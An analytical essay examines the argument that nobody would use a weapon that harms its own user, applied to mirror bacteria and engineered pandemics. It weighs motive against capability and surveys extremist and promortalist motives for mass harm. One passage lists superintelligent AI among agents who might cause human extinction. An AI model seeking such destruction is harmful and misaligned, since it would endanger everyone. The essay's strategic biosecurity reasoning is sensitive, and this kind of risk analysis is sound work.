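# "Nobody would use it": how the argument depends on a weapon harming its user

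## What the argument says and what it assumes

"Nobody would use it" is a common reason for not worrying about a weapon or technology that could kill people on an enormous scale. The reasoning is that the harm would spread to everyone, including the user, and people don't attack themselves. People have applied this argument to nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Because the argument is about motives, someone who makes it can accept every claim about how destructive the weapon or technology would be, and often does.

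A reader made the argument about mirror bacteria in a comment on *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a December 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would have all of those molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in December 2024, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, that such a cell might evade immune systems and natural predators, spread through ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

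The commenter had read much of the 300-page technical report behind that warning and accepted its forecast, which the scientists call uncertain. The commenter was encouraged by how little anyone stood to gain from making a mirror bacterium: cheaper production of some drugs that may not work, and a biochemical stunt that might win a Nobel Prize. In the commenter's view, mirror life offers nothing comparable to fossil fuels, which are nearly indispensable, AI, which is useful now, or nuclear weapons, which can end a war. So "sensible people will refrain, and sensible lawmakers will forbid it." "Given the indiscriminate nature of mirror bacteria", the commenter also found it hard to believe that "any group will want to release it" to cause harm.

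The commenter makes two arguments. The first, about small benefits, concerns people who mean well, the scientists and funders who might have built mirror bacteria out of curiosity. It is probably right, and Adamala and colleagues make it too. The second, about release, concerns people who mean harm. The weak medical case for mirror bacteria is not evidence about how those people would act, so this argument needs separate support, and the only support the commenter gives is the word "indiscriminate".

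### Capability and motive

Analysts estimating the danger from an adversary usually consider its capability and intent separately. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in its *Risk Lexicon* (2010), defines capability as the "means to accomplish a mission, function, or objective" and intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". According to DHS, analysts commonly consider both when they estimate how likely a terrorist attack is. An adversary may have the intent but lack the capability, and DHS uses the word "threat" only for one that has both. "Motive" suits this subject better than "intent" because it is slightly wider, covering anything that might lead an actor (a person, a group or a state) to use a capability, including fear or the hope of extracting a concession.

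The pairing has a formula, which Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on disarmament in the Cold War:

Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

The multiplication sign matters. If either factor is zero, the product is zero, however large the other may be. Singer's own paper worked on the capability side, and concluded that the powers should hand their weapons to the United Nations for safekeeping. They did not. As Greenhough tells it, the Cold War threat fell to zero by the other route, when the Soviet Union collapsed and the intent went with it. (Zero is generous. The warheads were still there.)

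"Nobody would use it" amounts to the claim that the intent factor is zero. If it is exactly zero, the product is zero however lethal the weapon is and however low its price falls. If it is very small, capability still matters, and anything that puts the weapon within reach of more people increases the product. Much of the disagreement over this argument is about whether intent is zero or only very small. Both of Singer's factors are estimates, and a zero for intent is one person's judgement of what other people intend, which is usually harder to judge than what weapons they have.

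### The five premises

To get from "the harm would reach everyone" to "there is nothing to worry about" takes five assumptions.

1. The harm would reach the user and the people the user cares about.
2. Everyone able to use the capability would know this.
3. Everyone able to use it would care enough to refrain.
4. Threatening to use it would bring no gain.
5. Release could only be deliberate.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. Suppose that a release happens. By premise 5 it was not an accident, so some actor chose it. The harm was going to come back to that actor (premise 1), who knew this (premise 2) and cared enough to hold off (premise 3). This contradicts the supposition that the actor released the weapon, so there is no release. Misuse can also happen without a release, because it means any deliberate harmful use. Holding a country to ransom counts, even if the blackmailer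 never carries out the threat. Premise 4 rules this out, provided nobody makes threats that gain them nothing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is a claim about every case: every way of using the capability, every actor who has it, every threat, every release. A single exception, even an atypical one, makes a premise false, and the argument depends on all five.

A single exception shows that the proof has failed and the chance of a catastrophe may not be zero, though it doesn't make a catastrophe likely. Someone then has to estimate that chance, which "nobody would use it" seemed to make unnecessary.

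The premises also apply only to actors who are able to use the weapon, so someone who wants to end the world but doesn't know how is not a counterexample to premise 3. Nobody can yet make mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues judged in 2024 that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments. The claim that everyone able to release a mirror bacterium would refrain is therefore a prediction about people who can't yet be identified.

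For years, leading researchers on mirror life did not see that it could be dangerous. Their mistake weakens what sounds like the argument's safest premise, that anyone able to build such a weapon would understand what it could do. Several laboratories had mirror life as a long-term goal, and according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the researchers expected it to interact little with ordinary life and so be harmless. When *WIRED* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, Church initially answered that they could not infect us; Church later signed the warning. Adamala and colleagues admit that most of its signatories began as sceptics. None of these people wished anyone harm, but fear for oneself restrains only those who know there is something to fear.

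Accidents are the obvious way premise 5 could fail. DHS distinguishes an "accidental hazard", which comes from "negligence, error, or unintended failure", from an "intentional hazard", which comes from a deliberate act. Adamala and colleagues worry about both, and note that laboratory accidents happen with some regularity, even in high-containment facilities. An accident needs no motive, so even proof that nobody has a motive would not reduce the risk of one. An accident would not disprove "nobody would use it", which is a claim about use, but it would disprove the conclusion that tends to follow, that there is no need to worry.

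Premise 4 depends on premises 1 to 3. If everyone knows that carrying out a threat would ruin whoever made it, the threat is hard to believe, and a threat that nobody believes gains nothing. But a threat can work without being very believable if the other side is unsure and has a lot to lose. Another commenter on the same LessWrong post speculated that countries might one day explicitly threaten to create mirror pathogens. A government that built one only as a bargaining chip would still have it in a laboratory, where it could escape by accident, so a failure of premise 4 can cause premise 5 to fail too.

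The argument assumes that people who could use the weapon would care enough to refrain. Two of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that it was "hard to imagine" anyone wanting mirror bacteria as a weapon, but in the same sentence they gave a possible exception, an extremist group that wanted to cause as much harm as it could.

### Two senses of "indiscriminate"

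The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which requires a few definitions. Blowback is the part of a weapon's harm that returns to its user or the user's side. A capability has indiscriminate effects when it harms the user and the user's side as much as everyone else, so that blowback is as bad as it can be. In targeted misuse, the harm falls mainly on people the user wants to hurt and largely spares the user's side. Most real weapons fall somewhere between these extremes. The user decides who counts as their side, which might be a nation or a few hundred fellow believers.

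In the law of war, "indiscriminate" has a different meaning. It describes an attack that does not distinguish military targets from civilians, which the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids. The standard example is the V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets that Germany fired in the last year of the Second World War. Their crews could do little more than point them toward a large city, so the attacks were indiscriminate in the legal sense, even though they put Berlin in no danger.

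A weapon can thus be indiscriminate in the legal sense without harming its user. The claim that a weapon is too indiscriminate for anyone to want works only if "indiscriminate" means that the user would suffer too. If it means that the weapon kills civilians along with soldiers, that gives a decent person a reason to hold back, but not someone who wants the civilians dead. The commenter on mirror bacteria clearly meant the danger to the user. In looser conversation, people confuse the two senses and may treat a weapon's harm to civilians as if it were a danger to the user.

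### Three meanings of "nobody"

"Nobody", like "indiscriminate", is ambiguous. It can mean that no sensible person would use the capability, that no state would, or that no actor ever would.

The claim about sensible people is easy to support. Anyone can ask themselves, their friends and their colleagues whether they want to start a global plague, and the answer will be no. The claim is also nearly true by definition, since few of us would still call someone sensible after they had released one.

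The claim about states is more substantive, and historical evidence can support or undermine it. Governments have territory and populations to lose, and they employ officers trained to ask what a weapon is useful for. But the claim doesn't cover groups or individuals. While only a few governments have a capability, "no state would use it" and "no actor would use it" are nearly equivalent, but the difference grows as the capability gets cheaper and others can acquire it.

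The five premises require "not one actor", which is by far the hardest of the three readings to support. The claim is about the most extreme person among everyone able to use the weapon, so what the typical person would do hardly matters. That extreme person is unlikely to be among the friends and colleagues anyone thinks to ask. Even a hundred sincere refusals from reasonable people are almost no evidence about what someone who wants a massacre would do.

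The argument can shift from one meaning to another within two sentences. In the comment on mirror bacteria, the commenter writes that "sensible people will refrain", then drops the word "sensible" and doubts that "any group" would want a release. The only evidence offered about groups that are not sensible is the adjective "indiscriminate", but indiscriminate harm would deter them only if they minded being killed themselves.

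Ordinary speech makes it easy to treat "hardly anyone" as "nobody." People say "Nobody swims here in January" even if one person does, because they only mean that hardly anyone does. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but not when a single use of a weapon would be the catastrophe.

### Who says the first premise aloud

Many people who make the argument know what it assumes. One of them wrote a long comment under another LessWrong post, *Why biological weapons are scary and what we can do about it*. The commenter writes that "almost nobody" is likely to use biological weapons, and the "almost" is deliberate, because the claim covers only "any approximately rational actor", which can mean simply someone who is neither shockingly stupid nor raving mad. For such an actor, the point of a weapon is to make enemies do what the actor wants. A disease serves that purpose badly, because an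 attacker who promises to stop once the enemy gives in may be unable to. The commenter also states premise 1 explicitly, saying that a release large enough to wipe out an enemy would probably do massive damage to the attacker as well.

The same commenter grants that deterrence is the one use for which a biological weapon might be effective, but says it would usually be a poor deterrent because the enemy has to believe the owner would use it, potential allies would recoil, and it might backfire. The commenter also concedes that "omnicidal maniacs", who want as many deaths as possible for their own sake, are an exception to premise 3, but describes them as rare, poorly resourced, isolated and usually incompetent. The commenter does not discuss accidental release. The commenter advises weighting one's concern by the likelihood of use, but following that advice still requires estimating how small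 the likelihood is.

The everyday version has none of these qualifications. People say that nobody would be stupid enough to use the weapon, and in calling its use stupid they assume premises 1 to 3. Using it is stupid only if the harm comes back to the user, the user could have known that it would, and the user minds. Someone who used it after finding a way to keep the harm off their own side would be wicked rather than stupid. Because the everyday speaker doesn't say that the user would suffer too, people seldom ask whether that is true. The commenter on mirror bacteria was an exception and gave the reason in one adjective.

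## The case that almost nobody would use a weapon that harms its user

Specialists in biological weapons usually argue that these weapons are bad at what people want weapons to do. They seldom say that using one would be stupid. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), Abi Olvera reported on interviews with biosecurity professionals who had spent decades in laboratories. The interviews pointed to two main reasons why attacks are so rare: biological weapons are hard to make, and they are poor weapons even for someone who can make them.

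An attacker can't time the spread of a virus or aim it, because it goes wherever infected people take it. Vaccinating one's own side beforehand would be hard to hide and would give the plan away. Olvera argues that people who want to do harm still weigh costs and benefits, and that for almost any purpose they would do better with a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. All of these are cheaper, quicker to prepare and easier to control. She applies the same reasoning to AI, which may make parts of the biological work easier but also helps people plan bombings and cyberattacks. In her view, AI does not yet do much to change which weapon they would pick.

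Olvera's argument is better than "nobody would be stupid enough" because it doesn't assume that attackers fear for their lives. It assumes only that they care about getting what they want, which is a much safer assumption. A suicide bomber, for example, doesn't fear death but still wants the bomb to go off in the right place.

Whether a group would use such a weapon depends on what it wants. In *Pathogens as Weapons*, the political scientist Gregory Koblentz (2003) points out that terrorists with a nationalist or ideological grievance usually have political goals, which killing many civilians with an outlawed weapon would damage. He makes an exception for extremist religious groups, which have no broad public to alienate and may believe that mass murder is permitted. Koblentz wrote that very few groups had ever wanted to use biological weapons on a large scale, and that none of those had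 developed the capability.

The LessWrong commenter who wrote that "almost nobody" would use biological weapons made a similar exception for omnicidal people, but was reassured that they are rare and usually incompetent. Another reader replied that anything that lets such people succeed with less competence is frightening. The two hardly disagreed about motive, but the commenter was also relying on a limit on capability, since incompetence is reassuring only while an attack remains difficult to carry out.

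David Manheim, who founded the research group Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that most people don't want to do terrorism and that "they're busy."

### Why states would gain little

Governments might want a terrible weapon to deter enemies without ever meaning to use it, as many do with nuclear weapons. Koblentz argues that biological weapons are badly suited to this. A strategic deterrent works when an enemy knows that its victim could do unacceptable damage in return, even after a successful surprise attack. Experts can calculate what a nuclear warhead will do, and nothing protects a city from it. The effects of a biological weapon are delayed, variable and hard to predict, and a retaliating state may not be able to choose a favourable time and place. The enemy can also use defences such as vaccines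 beforehand and drugs afterwards.

The need for secrecy also makes biological weapons hard to use as a deterrent. Much of their effect depends on surprise, so revealing one helps the enemy prepare for it, but an enemy won't be frightened by a weapon it doesn't know about. Koblentz cites a nineteenth-century newspaper's complaint that knives and sword canes were useless for defence and "fit only for attack".

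Furmanski (2015) reached the same conclusion in reply to Seth Baum, who had proposed that non-contagious biological weapons partly replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Furmanski argues that a deterrent has to assure retaliation, and that a biological weapon may fail because of the weather. The United States ran an offensive biological weapons programme from 1942 to 1969, but by Furmanski's account the only branch of the armed forces that showed much enthusiasm for the results was the Chemical Corps, which sponsored the work.

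These arguments are about unreliability, and they would apply even to a weapon that posed no danger to its owner. Baum proposed weapons that don't spread from person to person, so blowback was barely relevant. The arguments are good support for the premise that threatening to use such a weapon would gain nothing, but much weaker support for the claim that no state would attack with one. Koblentz thinks some might. Surprise helps whoever strikes first, so the feature that ruins these weapons as deterrents makes them attractive to a state unhappy with its position and willing to use force to change it. Koblentz adds that most states are not like this.

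The case about states is stronger for diseases that spread around the world. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) calls pandemic agents "strategically useless to nation-states" because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately. Esvelt doubts that better targeting would make them much more useful to a powerful country, since the harm would still be slow and everyone could see whom it spared. A rogue state might want one as a deterrent, but would struggle to prove that a new virus worked as claimed. Esvelt concedes that governments can act against their own interests, and gives the Soviet weapons programme as an example.

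Esvelt calls these agents useless to states, but says in the same sentence that terrorists might acquire and release them, so the paper doesn't support the claim that nobody would use a pandemic as a weapon. The paper, subtitled *Preparing for a Future in which Thousands Can Release New Pandemics*, sorts possible adversaries by what they would want from a pandemic agent. It counts fewer than fifteen powerful nations, fewer than ten rogue states, and more than a thousand each of "extremists", who would use it to coerce, and "zealots", who would simply use it. The last two numbers are guesses, but they explain why Esvelt is alarmed despite thinking that states have almost no reason to use such a weapon.

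Keeping states restrained may also take continued effort. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has published a collection of essays on how to make biological weapons unattractive to governments. It chose this subject because many states have plenty of money and the relevant science has peaceful uses, so controls on materials and knowledge probably won't stop them. The essays would be unnecessary if governments already had no possible motive for wanting these weapons.

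### "Nobody" and "very few"

The argument has an absolute version, that no actor would ever use a weapon that harms its user, and a graded version, that very few would and the risk is therefore small.

Among eminent specialists, Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, came closest to an absolute version of the argument when he called biological weapons "ridiculous weapons that nobody is interested in having". Koblentz quotes the remark to reject it. The United States could give up its biological weapons in 1969 because it had nuclear weapons and a formidable conventional army. Other countries were not so well placed, and the Soviet Union expanded its own programme soon afterwards. Schelling also seems to have meant only governments by "nobody", since he went on to mention what "the other side" might buy.

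The other specialists qualify their claims. Olvera writes that a different weapon is better for "almost any real-world objective", but that this doesn't mean "we should be complacent". After many conversations about biosecurity, the essayist Abhishaike Mahajan found general agreement that a real bioterrorist attack was "a low probability event". Mahajan also thought that a state prepared to break the rules would choose chemical or nuclear weapons because they are easier to control. Mahajan's remarks come from a hostile reply by oliviahelens, *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity* (2026), but "low probability" is Mahajan's own phrase.

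The specialists have good reason to be careful. Weighing harms against benefits shows what would serve most people's goals, and most people act accordingly, which supports the conclusion that very few people would use such a weapon. Concluding that nobody would use it requires a further argument that no one has unusual goals or bad judgement, and none of these writers makes that argument.

The graded version doesn't specify how few "very few" is, how many people are able to use the weapon, or how much damage one of them could do, so two people can accept it and still disagree enormously about the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, writes that people who want to wreak global destruction are "mercifully rare", yet he has published one of the higher estimates of biological risk.

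### Critics of the high estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Thorstad (2023) examined Ord's arguments one at a time in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* and found much familiar information about laboratory accidents, old weapons programmes and cheaper biotechnology, but very little support for a figure as high as 1 in 30.

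Some of Thorstad's objections concern motive. Ord suggests that states could seek to deter attacks with a pathogen that threatens all of humanity. Thorstad replies that states already have "a much more targeted deterrent in the form of nuclear weapons", so the suggestion needs more argument than the one sentence Ord gives it. Ord's main example of a group that wanted to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and adds that even if such groups exist, this doesn't show that biotechnology will soon give them the means.

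Thorstad is right that a number this alarming needs more support than Ord gives it. But showing that an estimate is poorly supported doesn't establish the right one, and Thorstad says Ord's claim about states may be true. Thorstad also cites experts who have found little evidence that amateur biology is dangerous. A commenter objected that Ord was writing about the whole period to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 could be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, which nobody could have empirical evidence of yet.

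In *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”*, the bioethicist Søren Holm (2017) challenges bioethicists' warnings about bioterrorism. Holm writes that they have made such predictions since the 1970s, each time a new technology comes along, and often with the same examples. Holm reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. There are evil people bent on mass destruction, and biology is one way to achieve it. The new technology will make a dangerous pathogen easier and cheaper to produce, and easier to hide from the authorities. So bioterrorists will probably use it, and since a major attack would be very bad, bioethicists should take the risk very seriously.

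Holm, a leading critic of these warnings, accepts the premise about evil people as true and uncontroversial, even though the absolute version of "nobody would use it" denies it. Holm doubts the later steps, which are that the technology makes things so easy and that "easier" means "likely". Holm also thinks the argument behind the warnings survives because it is useful to the people who make it. It lets them claim to be working on a bigger problem than everyone else, and it scares readers into accepting their solutions.

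Olvera and Furmanski raise similar suspicions. Olvera says that advocacy groups have incentives to dwell on worst cases, while the people who know the most are in laboratories and government and don't write about the subject in public. Furmanski says that careers and budgets in the weapons programmes depended on impressing officials with how dangerous the weapons were. These suspicions are a reason to check alarming estimates carefully, but they don't establish how far to lower them.

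Holm's most substantial argument is about scale. Following a common definition, Holm counts an attack as catastrophic only if it kills at least a tenth of the world's population, which would make it about twice as deadly as the 1918 flu. An attack that killed a million people would be by far the worst terrorist attack in history but would still fall far short of that threshold. Governments would respond with surveillance and regulation on a huge scale, making a second attack much harder. A catastrophic attack would therefore have to happen before any large but lesser one, which Holm calls "possible, but not very likely".

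That reasoning works well for weapons whose effects grow with the attacker's skill and resources, because smaller successes come first and serve as a warning. It works less well for a contagious disease, because most of the deaths come after the attacker has finished and their number depends on how far the disease spreads, so even the first success might be large. Holm also assumes the crackdown would work in every country where someone might try again. Holm concludes that bioterrorism is an important problem that needs attention, but that bioethicists shouldn't make more noise about it than about systemic injustice.

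Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, critics whom Thorstad quotes, come closer to denying the motive itself. They list as a "myth" the idea that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. But they also say that an attack would "most likely" be crude and cause far fewer casualties than in the usual scenarios. That forecast is about the typical attacker, so it doesn't rule out an exception.

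### What a short list of attacks can show

The best evidence for the graded version is how rare bioterrorist attacks have been. According to Olvera, only one since the 1980s has been fatal, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The other incidents she lists, none of them fatal, include a salmonella attack meant to influence a local election, a release of crop-eating flies in California and two attempts to send ricin, a poison, through the post. Meanwhile, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the publication that having the skills doesn't necessarily translate into wanting to use them for bioterrorism.

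Most biologists couldn't make a biological weapon, and the low count is evidence about motive only for people who could have carried out an attack. It therefore doesn't show that thousands of people had the capability and hardly any had the motive.

Nobody knows how many people that is. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, and their answers were more than a hundredfold apart. Matt Sharkey of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students, narrowed them down by skills and equipment, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. Including the private sector could raise that to roughly 9,000 to 30,000. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute started with 400,000 to 700,000 people but arrived at only 40 to 70, because he made much stricter assumptions about who has the necessary knowledge,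 the right laboratory and enough unsupervised time there. The two disagreed mainly about how difficult one step is and whether anyone would notice the work. Olvera used the higher figure as a rough guide.

The small number of incidents is decent evidence of restraint if Sharkey's figure is right, but almost no evidence of it if Montague's is. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable person in a thousand would be willing to attack. Montague's 40 to 70 people would probably include no one willing, so we would expect no incidents, just as we would if the true share were zero. Sharkey's 20,000 would include about twenty willing people, so a nearly empty record would be a strong reason to think that one in a thousand is too high.

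In *Tacit Knowledge*, the second part of her series, Olvera argues that the main obstacle is practical skill, which people acquire over years of failing at the bench under someone who already has it, and which written instructions don't supply. A reader who had worked with DNA thought this slightly exaggerated. If Olvera is right, that is reassuring about the present, but it also has a consequence she didn't intend: the more would-be attackers a lack of skill has stopped, the less we can infer from the rarity of attacks about how many people wanted to try.

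The two explanations also lead to different forecasts. As the work gets easier, attacks should stay fairly rare if hardly anyone wants to carry one out, but become more common if the difficulty is what has kept them rare. "None of these difficulties is permanent", Olvera writes, and even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected that laboratory robots guided by AI could eventually make the skills much easier to pass on. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive. Batalis doesn't think history can settle which explanation is correct. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else held people back.

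Counting only fatal attacks also makes the motive look rarer than it is. Someone who tries to kill thousands and fails has the same motive as someone who succeeds. Holm mentions that Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attacks in 1993 failed so completely that the authorities identified them only when police investigated the cult after the subway attack two years later. Other failures may never have come to light. oliviahelens treats the failed attacks as strong evidence that the motive exists and that the attackers lacked competence. The "Lucretius problem" of the title, named after the Roman poet, is the habit of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can. The failures show that "nobody would use a biological weapon" is false, but they don't show that a successful catastrophic attack is, as oliviahelens puts it, "closer to an inevitability".

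The record is also limited in what it can show about a weapon that harms its user. Neither anthrax nor ricin spreads from person to person as flu does, so whoever posted those letters had little reason to fear for their own family or town, and fear of blowback can't explain why there have been so few attacks of that kind. As far as anyone knows, no private person has ever been able to start a plague that would kill their own side along with everyone else, so the record contains no example of someone who could have done it, considered it, and decided not to.

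## The case that a few people would use it anyway

One reply to "nobody would use it" is that some people would use the weapon even though it would harm everyone, including them. No private person has ever had such a weapon, so the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued the point with an imaginary one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### Easy nukes

An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks us to suppose that, if physics were different, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to keep this secret. But other physicists would have worked it out too, and before long any inventive science student could have done it. No government could confiscate all the world's glass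 and metal. Bostrom expects that "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" (people out to avenge a defeat) and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

The story relies on a condition that Bostrom calls "diverse motivations", which is that the world contains a very large number of actors with a wide but recognizably human range of motives. Many mostly want money, power, status or comfort for themselves. But some, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would "act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". Ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity might drive them. Bostrom claims more generally that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of humanity would choose it.

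Bostrom says it almost follows from the law of large numbers that a few people would use such a weapon, once we assume that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting the destruction it would cause. The conclusion depends almost entirely on that assumption. If the chance is one in a million, a hundred million people will include about a hundred who want it. But the law of large numbers doesn't establish that the chance is one in a million rather than one in a trillion. The assumption is easy to accept for destroying a city, because people already commit massacres with whatever weapons they have. Wanting to kill everyone, including oneself, is stranger, so the assumption needs separate evidence in that case.

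The easy nukes story also requires less extreme motives than it seems to. Civilization falls because hundreds of people each destroy a city, and none of them has to want that outcome. A bomber can be elsewhere when the bomb goes off, and an extortionist intends to survive and collect. If a single use of the weapon would kill everyone, an extortionist might still threaten to use it but would gain nothing by using it, and a revanchist would have no nation left to avenge. Only nihilists, the deluded, and perhaps a few curious people would still have a reason to use it.

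Another of Bostrom's scenarios, "moderately easy bio-doom", is closer to the weapons that the "nobody would use it" argument is about. In it, a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year could release a disease that kills billions. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, because it would take only one team.

Even that disease wouldn't kill everybody. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as the devastation of civilization. Someone who released a disease that deadly, and was as likely to die of it as anyone else, would face roughly the odds of Russian roulette. Most people would find that risk appalling, but a person could take it without being suicidal. The claim that the harm would reach the user covers both certain death and a one-in-seven chance of it, and more people would accept the chance.

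### Who would press the button

The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to work out who might use such a weapon anyway. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagined a world in which every citizen has access to a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die, which Torres calls being both suicidal and omnicidal.

Most actors we usually think of as dangerous fail this test. States generally want to survive. Political terrorists want to change the world, so they need it to continue to exist, and even suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots die for a group they want to survive. Torres concludes that neither North Korea nor al-Qaeda would press the button.

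Torres considers five kinds of agent: superintelligent AI, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors", who have some private grievance and who Torres thinks are probably the most numerous. Examples include Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999 and then killed themselves. Torres thinks they would plausibly have pressed the button if they had come to hate the whole world as they hated their schoolmates. Torres also thinks James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and wanted people to stop having babies, would "probably" have pressed a button that sterilized everybody. These are guesses, since all three men are dead and neither button exists.

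Torres is more cautious about organized groups. Some religious movements have wanted something close to the destruction of the world, and members of others have killed themselves, like the 39 members of Heaven's Gate who died in March 1997 expecting to board a spacecraft. Torres found no notable group that had combined the two, but still thinks one could emerge.

The most commonly cited case is Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), Aum turned to violence after failing to win election to Japan's parliament, and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, on 20 March 1995, killed thirteen people and injured thousands.

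Kallenborn and Ackerman count Aum among the groups that have tried to destroy civilization, while Thorstad denies that it wanted to destroy humanity. Both can be right, because Aum wanted to start a world war but taught that people with great karma or under the cult's protection would survive. Its members were not trying to die along with everyone else, so they fail Torres's test.

Karma doesn't protect anyone from a virus, and a group that wrongly believes itself immune may release a weapon that would kill its own members. Aum is therefore weak evidence that people would knowingly accept the harm, but good evidence against the premise that everyone able to use such a weapon would know it would harm them too.

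In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) revised the earlier scheme by separating such people's aims from their motives. Torres lists four aims: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilization, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. Aum aimed for an apocalyptic war. Only extinction requires the user to die, so the doomsday button test leaves out many people who might use a weapon that merely put them in great danger. Torres also discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, and argues that researchers should combine the two approaches.

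### People who think extinction would be a kindness

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three kinds of belief that could lead a group to want humanity gone. The first, held by Aum, is that a corrupt world has to perish so that a better one can follow. The second is extreme environmentalism. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said of a button that would kill millions of people that "I would sacrifice myself without hesitating" to press it. The third is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral view that what matters is reducing suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to favour a "benevolent world-exploder", who would end suffering by killing everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted it.

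Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, argues that people with such beliefs make past attacks a poor guide to future ones. Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics early, points out that terrorists use terror as a political tool. Someone who cares above all about suffering, or about the natural world, might instead think that killing everyone would be a tragedy but would still leave the world better off. That person would have no interest in a small attack, which would cause misery without bringing the goal any closer. On this account, such people have done nothing so far because no attack within their reach would have served their goal, and they would become a threat only once a few people could kill everyone.

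If Kaufman is right, the absence of such people from the history of terrorism is no evidence either way about whether they exist. Kaufman says these views are uncommon, and that most radical environmentalists would see human extinction as a disaster. But he also says the views are disproportionately common among "serious engineering-minded folks", who could work carefully in secret for years. This is the most worrying claim in the essay, and Kaufman gives no data for it.

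Eighteen months later, on 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old with beliefs of this kind, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, an affidavit attributes the attack to a belief that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that "non-existence is best". *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) reports that the bomb injured four people and killed only Bartkus. His apparent manifesto identified its author as a "promortalist". Promortalists accept efilism (from "life" spelled backwards), which holds that all sentient life should end because living involves suffering. They add that it's better for sentient beings to die sooner, whether they agree to it or not.

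Bartkus is much better evidence for the reply than anyone in Torres's examples, because Bartkus seems to meet both halves of Torres's test by having stated a wish for life to end and being willing to die. The case also counts against part of Kaufman's argument, since Bartkus did bother with a small attack. It is less clear whether Bartkus would have used a plague, because according to the manifesto, death should be "preferably peaceful rather than some disease or accident".

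Prosecutors also charged another man with helping to supply the attack, and said he shared Bartkus's views. If the allegation is true, even someone with beliefs this unusual found a helper.

A person's reason for wanting human extinction also affects which weapon they would choose. Someone who wants humans gone for nature's sake has a strong reason to avoid mirror bacteria, which might also wipe out many other species. An efilist lacks that reason, because efilists want animal life to end as well.

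Very few people who hold views like these are violent. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, wants humanity to die out but rejects violence and coercion. David Benatar, the philosopher best known for arguing that it is wrong to have children, has denied any connection with the movement's more fascist elements.

### The FBI's nihilists

In spring 2025, US prosecutors began using the term "nihilistic violent extremists" in court papers. The FBI's definition covers people who commit crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to make it collapse. This category seems to match the apocalyptic residual.

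In September 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau had 1,700 open domestic terrorism investigations and that "a large chunk" of them concerned nihilistic violent extremism (Phillips, 2025, *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*). In the *Statement of Kash Patel* (2026), written for a Senate budget hearing in May, he named these extremists, along with anarchists, as the greatest domestic extremist threat and said that the number of cases was rising. There have been fewer arrests. Just Security cites a preliminary review of federal cases that found a little over two dozen in recent years that would clearly fit the new label.

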